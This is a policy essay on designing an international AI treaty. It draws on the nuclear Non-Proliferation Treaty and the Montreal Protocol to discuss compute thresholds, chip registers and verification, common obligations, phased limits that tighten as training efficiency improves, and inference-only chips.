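President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size would complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days. A cluster a third of that size would need less than 90 days, yet its owner would not have had to report the hardware. A treaty that used chips to check a limit on training would have to derive one threshold from the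 other.

### A goal quantity for chips

For an AI treaty, the goal quantity would be the number of missing chips that could complete a forbidden run before inspectors noticed. To find it, divide the size of the run by the number of operations that one chip can perform in the time available:

chips = training limit ÷ (top speed × share of top speed in use × time)

The earlier example used 40% of an H100's top speed, since chips in a large run spend time waiting for data or for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^24 would need about 320.

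| Forbidden run | Detection within 30 days | Detection within 90 days | Detection within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 chips | 32,000 chips | 7,900 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 chips | 3,200 chips | 790 chips |
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 chips | 320 chips | 79 chips |

These figures are illustrative, and the choice of time matters almost as much as the limit. An inspectorate that checked every chip once a year would have to be able to notice 7,900 missing chips to rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations. If it checked every month, it could overlook many more without missing a completed run. So a treaty could make up for imprecise counting with more frequent checks, up to a point.

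The assumptions should also lean towards caution. The IAEA considers what it cannot rule out, and by that standard, assuming 40% of the H100's usual top speed may be too low. Developers can train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. If a cheating state could do this without losing efficiency elsewhere, every figure in the table would fall by half. Newer chips would further reduce the number needed, since one Nvidia B200 does the work of more than two H100s. Counting in H100 equivalents accounts for such differences between chips, much as the Montreal Protocol's weights do for different chemicals.

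Owners should have to declare their chips at a threshold far below the goal quantity, because a cheating state could combine several small clusters. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run. The low threshold makes sense as protection against pooling, but it would require a great many ordinary owners to register.

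### Are chips like fissile material?

Some proposals treat chips as AI's version of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a regime modelled on the NPT in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, describes his plan but warns against using nuclear controls as a template. It argues that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, that private companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it, and that people use AI in almost every part of the economy.

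The claim about tracking is too broad. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, but measurements of plutonium in a processing plant always have a margin of error. The claim is much stronger for trained models. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, emphasises that people can copy, transfer and adapt them. Unlike plutonium, a leaked model can be copied, and a limit on chips can slow the use of those copies but cannot recall them. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the original did.

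People draw the nuclear comparison in different ways. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, according to Minval. In that comparison, chips seem closer to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than to the material itself. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but chips remain after a training run, and the same 32,000 chips could complete four runs of 10^26 operations in a year.

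The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium at its Natanz plant and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. These limits were meant to extend Iran's break-out time to about a year. The negotiators had to consider how much the centrifuges could produce in a given time, which is also the basis of the chip calculation. But they could also limit the enriched uranium itself, and an AI treaty would struggle to do the same for models.

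AI's civilian uses raise a more serious objection. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's general usefulness makes it fundamentally different from nuclear technology. Uranium has civilian uses too, but most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than 5%, far below bomb grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. AI chips have no comparable property, because the same model of chip can run a hospital's software or train a frontier system. The closest substitute is the number of chips that fast connections join into one cluster, but it is a weak one because large commercial services also need big clusters.

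*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Hickey uses the history of a US-Soviet missile treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Inspectors could then enforce a limit without treating every large data centre as suspect.

Private ownership looks like less of an obstacle. Private utilities own most of Japan's nuclear power plants, and the IAEA inspects them because the Japanese government has accepted safeguards for the whole country. An AI treaty could likewise reach companies through their governments. The companies' business model is harder to reconcile with strict control. War on the Rocks notes that nuclear-armed states work hard to keep their weapons in their own custody, while AI companies depend on distributing their products quickly and widely.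 This is a good reason to put the main controls on chips and training, before there is a product to distribute.

The case for the comparison rests mainly on how few companies supply advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this concentration gives governments leverage over hardware that they do not have over data or algorithms. They also accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

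Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but it does not show that counting chips would work. Counting material was also not the only check on nuclear proliferation. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, American pressure ended early weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and cost ended those in Sweden and Switzerland.

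How closely chips resemble fissile material also depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The 32,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 would draw about 22 megawatts before cooling, so their owner would need a large building and a substantial grid connection. The 320 for a run of 10^24 would draw about 0.2 megawatts and fit into 40 standard servers, which could stand in one room of an ordinary office building. A limit of 10^26 is therefore much easier to police, but outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs had passed it by 2025. Anyone who believes models trained with far less compute are dangerous would have to accept a treaty that is much harder to verify.

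## Setting the minimum that every party must meet

Once negotiators have chosen what to limit, they have to decide whether every party will have the same minimum obligations. The NPT's drafters chose unequal duties, the Montreal Protocol's drafters chose common limits, and both choices had drawbacks.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT's strictest duties fall on states without nuclear weapons. Besides renouncing nuclear weapons, they must put all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. Under the treaty text published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the first members had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to open talks with the IAEA, and 18 months after that to bring a safeguards agreement into force. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections, although all of them voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites.

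The promises that non-nuclear states received in return are much vaguer. Article IV entitles them to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, which leaves suppliers to decide what is possible. Article VI requires the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament, but no inspector checks whether they do.

Non-nuclear states have spent decades trying to make Article VI more precise. The treaty originally guaranteed only 25 years of operation, which gave them some leverage. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely and adopted political commitments that included completing a test ban by 1996. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the 2010 review conference adopted a 64-point action plan. None of these commitments set a date for disarmament itself. The International Court of Justice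 advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. But when the Marshall Islands sued over the issue in 2014, the court dismissed the cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the rule.

The nuclear-weapon states have made real reductions. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times today's number. But most of the cuts followed deals between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, as Geo News reported.

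At the 2026 Review Conference, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts of a final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft dropped or weakened language on a successor to New START, on pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and on a halt to producing bomb material. It also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept this version.

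The conference still failed, because delegates could not agree on a paragraph stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Goodman notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over regional disputes. So Article VI did not directly cause any of the three failures, but it remains a source of resentment. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain if they neglected their own. Six months later, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

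No state has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over disarmament, but the treaty's unequal obligations have caused other resistance. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and Brazil has cited slow disarmament as a reason to reject the Additional Protocol, which expands inspections. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states obtained a nearly universal ban on new nuclear powers but have found it hard to persuade everyone to tighten it.

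### Montreal's common limits

Article 2(11) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets any party take stricter measures than the common limits require. The European Community, for example, ended nearly all its CFC production at the end of 1994, a year before the Protocol required it.

A common limit has to be acceptable to reluctant states, and in 1987 this made the Montreal Protocol's limit weak. American negotiators sought to cut CFCs by up to 95%, the European Community wanted far less, and they settled on a 50% cut by 1999. Scientists soon showed that this cut would not stop ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Negotiators also wrote an exception to accommodate the Soviet Union's five-year plan. A party with CFC plants already under construction could finish them by the end of 1990 and use their output, as long as its consumption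 stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person a year. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund.

The low starting point did less damage than it might have, because the parties could raise it. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

### Conditions for an AI floor

The experience of the two treaties suggests four conditions by which to judge a floor for AI:

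- It should be specific enough for lawyers from rival states to agree on whether someone has broken it. Article VI is not.
- An outsider should be able to check it without taking the state's word.
- Each state should be able to meet it by its own actions. A government can order a company to stop a training run, but it cannot conclude a disarmament treaty alone.
- It should change what at least some important states would otherwise do. The Vienna Convention would fail this test.

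### Reporting and testing

The least demanding minimum would be a duty to report serious incidents. Each state would pass a law that defined an incident, set a deadline for developers to report it and required the reports to be passed on to a treaty body. Outsiders could easily check that the law existed, but if a country filed no reports, they would find it harder to tell whether there had been no incidents or the country had hidden them. Scholefield and colleagues want members of the public to be able to report harm too, which would help when the victim is outside the developer's control, as Hugging Face was.

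Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Scholefield and colleagues accept this, but argue that people may support stricter rules only once they have seen concrete harm. That is plausible, but the EU and California already require such reports, so this minimum would change little for developers under those laws.

A stricter minimum would require each state to make developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. States would also have to set standards for protecting model files, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Cloud companies might have to verify who rents large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers.

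Auditing computer security is fairly familiar, since inspectors already do it at nuclear power plants, but the testing of AI models is less mature. Small changes in the wording of a test's questions can alter a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, adds that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably no help in making a weapon, but one that passes may not be much help either. He suggests more convincing experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the task.

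Access to a rival's models would remain a problem. British and American government institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Britain and the United States are allies. The United States and China would more likely each test their own models and ask the other to accept the results. If a treaty required only testing, a developer could also discover a danger and release the model anyway.

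### Audits with a duty to stop

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would close this gap. It would apply to all models above a compute threshold, whether built by companies or governments, for civilian or military use. Each state would need a law giving a public body, such as an AI safety institute, access to a model's inner workings at set intervals during development. If that body judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, including whether its staff took safety seriously.

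The institutes would set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals that range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The lower figure could cover university laboratories, while the higher one would cover mainly large companies.

Outsiders could check whether audits took place on schedule and, with some access to the data centre, whether a developer had obeyed an order to stop. They would have more trouble judging whether the institute had made the right decision. The proposal does not define unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues point to the American nuclear regulator, which aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so two institutes could examine the same system and disagree in good faith.

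That would be a serious problem if parties had to recognise each other's audits. Suppose, for illustration, that any one institute has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and the developer applies in ten countries. If the institutes' errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The treaty would therefore need to stop developers from shopping around for approval.

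Scholefield and colleagues accept the common objection that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and would use it only to select models for closer study. They answer another common objection, that a treaty will take too long, by arguing that governments can start now with security audits, customer checks and incident reports. Their proposal is weaker where a government does not want to halt its own leading developer, because it leaves enforcement to each state. They suggest that an international inspectorate might reduce suspicion, but it would help with this problem only if it could also challenge a decision to let a model proceed.

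### A ban above a compute threshold

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter minimum in their draft agreement of November 2025. Each state would have to ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of older models beyond 10^23 FLOP. The second ban would prevent developers from getting around the first limit by building on an existing frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to show officials its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing at the site. Some uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars, could be exempt.

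Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The state would keep a register of the chips' locations, types and numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved any chips. Broken chips would remain on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

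These duties are specific, and visiting inspectors could check many of them. Hidden chips would be a harder problem. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and their threshold is well below that.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would not last without one. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. Under their assumptions about training efficiency, 16 H100s could finish that run in nine days, and their owner would not have had to declare them.

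It would be hard to define exactly which research the ban covers, and harder still to detect a few people doing it in secret. Scher and colleagues propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. They acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but consider this a smaller risk than leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few people at one company.

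Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for the full agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages. Their case depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the costs, but a government that put the chance at one in a million would see the agreement as an expensive ban on a useful technology.

### Would states accept two classes?

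A minimum that applies to every party can still favour the states that are ahead in AI. The ban in Scher and colleagues' draft covers new training but not the use of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, most of them in the United States and China. A country without such a model could not train one after the agreement took effect. Anyone can download many of these models, which would narrow the gap, but the best ones are often private. The United States and China would also be the first members of the agreement's executive council, where each could veto changes to the thresholds.

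An openly two-class treaty would let the leading states keep frontier models while all others renounced them. Among those others, the states closest to building their own, whose restraint matters most, would be the hardest to persuade. Suppose, for illustration, that having its own frontier model is worth 40 to a country. A country with a 5% chance of building one gives up an expected value of 2 by renouncing it, while a country with a 50% chance gives up 20. An offer of access worth 10 would satisfy the first country but not the second.

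The NPT's drafters faced the same difficulty, but had advantages that AI negotiators would lack. Most countries had no serious plans for a bomb, and several that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Non-nuclear states could also give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. With AI, the frontier model is the commercial product, so renouncing it could mean depending on foreign companies across much of the economy, and a promise of military protection would do little to ease that concern.

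Drafters could instead base the classes on conduct. Haydn Belfield's plan does this by reserving powerful chips for states with adequate regulation, so any state could in principle qualify. But whoever judged the applications would have great power, and other countries would suspect the leading states of using it to protect their own companies.

Middle powers would probably refuse a permanent division. They might accept a temporary one if the leaders had to stop at a specified level, open their own data centres to inspectors and renegotiate by a fixed date. The NPT's history suggests middle powers should not give up the expiry date in exchange for political promises.

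### Access in return for restraint

Scholefield and colleagues think trade and sharing AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. Sharing could also appeal to leading states that want larger markets. But some forms of "access to AI" would spread the risk far more than others.

| What other states receive | What they could do with it | Could the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
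| Use of a model over the internet | Use its abilities, including for harm if the safeguards fail | Yes, immediately |
| Rented computing power | Train and run their own models | Yes, immediately |
| A place in a joint laboratory | Influence the research and learn the methods | Only partly, since staff would keep their knowledge |
| AI chips | Train and run models at home | No, but most chips have a useful life of only a few years |
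| A copy of the model | Run it, alter it and pass it on | No |
| Equipment for making chips | Produce more chips for many years | No |

Nuclear history gives good reason to be careful about the lower half of the table. India made the device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction between chips and the equipment used to make them. Under their draft, officials would normally approve chip sales between parties, because the buyer would have to accept monitoring. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of every member of the executive council, since a country could join, build an industry and then withdraw.

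A joint laboratory would give other countries a role in frontier research. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would allow training above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP only in such a laboratory. They do not recommend exempting an international laboratory from the rules of the treaty they propose. That seems wise, because shared ownership by several governments would not make a dangerous model safer.

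Access to AI over the internet is the easiest kind to control. Article V of the NPT, now largely forgotten, offered a similar kind of access. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs, while other articles barred those states from acquiring the devices. No non-nuclear state ever received this service, partly because of radioactive fallout. AI services already have many customers, so a similar promise could be worth much more.

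Recipients would still have reasons to hesitate, because a foreign supplier might be able to read what their ministries and companies typed into the model, or cut them off during a trade dispute. A treaty could require strict protection of users' data and, except in emergencies, allow a cut-off only after a formal finding that the recipient had broken the rules. Without such guarantees, a government might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it could run itself.

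## Phasing the limits in

Governments find a strict limit easier to accept if they have time to prepare for it. The Montreal Protocol therefore began with a freeze and set dates for later cuts, which the parties then brought forward. An AI treaty could start the same way. But developers can train a better model each year with the same amount of compute, so a limit on training compute would have to keep falling to prevent models from becoming more capable.

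### Montreal's timetable

Under the 1987 text, developed countries had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% and later by 50%. The parties tightened this schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992.

| CFC schedule | Freeze | Cuts | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, 1987 version | 1989 | 20% in 1993, 50% in 1998 | No date |
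| Developed countries, 1990 version | 1989 | 20% in 1993, 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997 | 2000 |
| Developed countries, 1992 version | 1989 | 75% in 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 | 2010 |

Most developed countries met the 1996 deadline, though Russia missed it. After that they could still produce or import CFCs for essential uses. A use qualified if it had no feasible substitute and was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. Each government asked for a specific quantity, an expert panel reviewed the request, and the parties decided. Asthma inhalers were the main exemption, and some developed countries were still requesting CFCs for them more than ten years after the deadline.

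Developed countries stopped making halons in 1994 but went on using recycled stocks. Aircraft still carry one of them, halon 1301, to put out fires, and delegates were discussing what to do about it as recently as July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

A developing country qualified for the later dates if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Countries that qualified could increase their use until the freeze. Because the test was per person, some very large consumers qualified, including China, which by the late 1990s was the world's biggest producer of CFCs. China closed nearly all its legal production in 2007, ahead of schedule.

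The Kigali Amendment on HFCs staggers the dates further by splitting developing countries into two groups. The later group consists mostly of hot countries that expected to need much more air conditioning.

| Group | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | None | 10% in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
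| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf monarchies | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

Each percentage is relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline years can be accidentally unfair. China's group uses the average for 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic had reduced some countries' consumption, so the parties had to make a special decision on those countries in 2023.

### Changing the dates and paying for the change

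The parties could speed up the CFC schedule because they did not need every legislature's consent. Any party can propose an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal, provided it includes a majority of the developed countries voting and a majority of the developing ones. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and it binds even those that voted against it. The parties used this procedure in 2007 to bring forward the developing countries' deadline for HCFCs, the temporary replacements for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030. They allowed 2.5% of the baseline until 2040 for servicing old equipment.

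In practice, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have always reached consensus. When two countries competed for a seat on the Implementation Committee in 2026, the head of the secretariat warned that a vote would be the first in the Protocol's history, according to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The parties settled the matter without a vote.

Expert panels supply much of the evidence for adjustments. Their first reports, in 1989, indicated that countries could end nearly all CFC use by 2000, and in 1990 the parties chose that date. Many of the technical experts come from industry, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they also know which substitutes work.

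The panels also estimate how much money developing countries need from the Multilateral Fund. The Fund can pay for a factory's new machines and training, for instance, but it doesn't cover the share of the costs that corresponds to foreign ownership. Donors have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991. The budget for 2024–2026 was just under $1 billion, the largest the parties had approved up to that point.

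Donors dispute the method as well as the total. The panel calculates the cost of cuts from each country's baseline, even though a country may already consume less than that. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted it to use actual consumption instead. Countries that use small quantities complain that they receive too little, since training and other fixed costs take up most of their funding.

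A fund for AI could use similar rules to pay for chip registers, inspectors and better computer security. It would be harder to compensate a country for the largest loss from complying, which is whatever it might have gained from a more capable model, because there would be no invoice to reimburse.

### Declare and freeze, then verify, then restrict

The ozone parties set limits first and improved their checks later. The freeze began in 1989, but the parties did not adopt their full procedure for handling breaches until 1992 or agree on a licensing system for imports and exports until 1997. They could wait because secretly making some extra CFCs gave a country no decisive advantage over its rivals, whereas secretly training a much better AI model might.

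This is a reason to put verification before any deep cuts in AI training. Declarations can start even earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that governments can track new chips considerably more easily than chips already sold. Every month without a register therefore adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

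A freeze could begin at the same time as the declarations. It might forbid any training run larger than the largest completed before the talks began, so that nobody could raise the limit by rushing to finish a larger run during the talks. A freeze is easier to accept than a cut, because no developer has to give up a model it already has. It is also easier to check with crude methods, since breaking it would require running tens of thousands of chips for months.

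The AI Futures Project, an American research group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends a similar order for domestic rules. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group sets out four options and suggests that the government start with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Officials could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

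Drafters would also have to decide what triggers each stage. If restrictions started only once verification worked, a government that opposed the restrictions could delay them by dragging out the technical talks. If the restrictions started on a fixed date, parties might have to stop training before they could check that their rivals had stopped. A reasonable compromise would fix the date but let the parties postpone it once, by a vote that had to include the United States and China.

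### Who should get extra time

Montreal's grace period did limited damage because harm to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of chemicals that countries release, and a country that consumed little could add only a little to that total. With AI, a single training run could matter more than thousands of smaller ones, and a late starter could use its extra years to reach the frontier.

Suppose the leading developers stop at 10^27 FLOP and a country with a grace period has trained models with up to 10^25. If each year the country quadruples the compute in its largest run and training methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. It would catch up in less than two years, while Montreal's grace period lasted at least ten.

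A country closer to the frontier would need less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind a leader and keeps going after the leader stops, catching up in 12 months in the baseline example. This takes longer than six months because the follower has been learning from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan chose the numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from national data.

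Letting countries catch up would increase the number that could break out quickly, even though it might seem fair. Ten countries just below a dangerous level would be harder to monitor than two. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, notes that current models already help researchers develop the next ones. The higher the level at which a pause begins, the faster a cheating developer could move beyond it.

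A better design would apply the ceiling on training to every country from the first day and give extra time only for other duties. A country with few officials might get three more years to register small clusters or set up an institute to audit models. It might also receive a growing allowance of chips for running approved models in hospitals, schools and businesses. Eligibility for these terms should depend on total computing power as well as the amount per person. Otherwise a large country could qualify, as China did under Montreal.

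Late starters would still object, with some reason, that a common ceiling preserves the leaders' head start. The access arrangements in the previous section could partly make up for this. A grace period for frontier training would satisfy late starters, but it would defeat the purpose of the freeze.

### A limit that weakens every year

The central problem for any AI timetable is that training methods improve. Suppose they become *g* times as efficient each year, and each year's cut leaves a fraction *c* of the previous compute cap. The effective training that the treaty permits then changes by a factor of *g* × *c* a year.

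If methods become three times as efficient each year and the parties halve the cap each year, the factor is 3 × ½, or 1.5. After three years the treaty would permit about 3.4 times as much effective training as at the start, even though the cap had fallen by seven-eighths. To hold effective training constant, *c* must equal 1/*g*, here a cut of two-thirds every year.

Nobody knows *g* precisely. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in early 2025 that it was a factor of about four a year. The table shows how much the choice of *g* matters.

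| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective training after three years, fixed cap | Effective training after three years, cap halved yearly | Yearly cut needed to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times the start | 0.7 times | 44% |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.4 times | 67% |
| 4 times | 64 times | 8 times | 75% |
| 5.3 times | 150 times | 19 times | 81% |

Halving the cap would be more than enough at the lowest rate and far too little at the highest. Ho and colleagues' data also ended in 2023, so the range may not describe current methods well. A treaty might also change the rate, because researchers often need large experiments to find better methods. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress since 2012 depended on scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern holds, a strict cap would weaken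 more slowly than the table suggests.

Montreal's adjustment procedure would be too slow for an AI treaty. An adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to legal effect, and by then AI methods could be three times as efficient. The protocol's expert panels must report at least every four years, and over four years a threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of 81.

The drafters of an AI treaty could instead write the yearly cut into the text and let the parties vote to change it. If the parties deadlocked, the cap would keep falling, whereas a deadlock under Montreal's rules leaves the old limit in place. With an automatic cut of two-thirds, effective training would shrink by 40% a year if efficiency rose by a factor of 1.8 a year, but grow by 77% a year if it rose by a factor of 5.3. A technical panel would therefore need to measure efficiency at least once a year.

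Steady cuts would also make the treaty harder to police. A cap that began at 10^26 FLOP and fell by two-thirds a year would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. A developer could then break it in 90 days with about 130 H100s, compared with 32,000 at the start. A cluster of 130 is close to the size at which Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become quite difficult to find.

As the threshold falls, parties might need to track chip-making machines as well as chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, argues that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because such a factory is too large and complex. Under a lower threshold, simpler factories would be good enough, and hiding one would become feasible.

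Even a perfectly adjusted cap on training would not stop capabilities from improving. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can get frontier-level results from a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP by using more compute at inference, when people use the model. The developer might have the model try a problem many times, or connect it to software that lets it plan and use tools. Parties that wanted to limit these gains would need some control over inference, which would affect many more businesses than a limit on training.

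### Looking for a substitute

Montreal's deadlines would have been much harder to meet without replacements for CFCs. Aerosol makers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, and electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them. Chemical companies sold HCFCs and HFCs for refrigerators. These replacements did the same job for the customer, though HFCs later became a problem because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

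The nearest thing to a substitute in AI policy is a different kind of chip. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Under the proposal, governments would stop companies from making chips that can train frontier models, but allow chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They think it could stop frontier training for about ten years.

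To train a model, a chip has to run it on some data, work backwards through it to calculate how each of its numbers should change, and then change them. Using the finished model requires only the first step. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for the other two. Some versions could even have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Chips with a built-in model exist, but few people want them while developers keep replacing their models, so a pause would make them a better investment.

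Under the plan, production of training-capable chips stops first. Inspectors register the existing chips and check that nobody uses them for training, while factories begin to make replacements. Owners then phase out the old chips. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol than most AI proposals, because it ends production of the harmful item and runs down the stock while a substitute takes over. It also has a version of the protocol's essential-use exemption. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, writing in Mint, suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work.

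Holliday says the paper considers only the case where the United States and China both want a pause and each needs to be sure the other is pausing too. The paper also depends on the small number of companies that supply chip factories. ASML, for example, relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian adds that cheating would have to be on an enormous scale. By his estimate, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

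That estimate is more accurate for the first year of a pause than for the last. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two chips after ten years. At the slowest rate in the table, it would take about 280. Mint acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on efficiency gains and that cheating may become easier to hide. A ten-year pause therefore requires either a large slowdown in those gains or the removal of nearly every training-capable chip. The plan is to remove the chips, but inspectors would have to find a very high proportion of those that companies have already bought.

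Training and inference also overlap more than the name "inference-only" suggests. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks many times and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. A cheating state could run them on permitted chips and use a small hidden stock of older chips to update the model. It could not do this if the permitted chips were unable to load an altered model, so restricting chips to approved models may matter more than restricting their operations.

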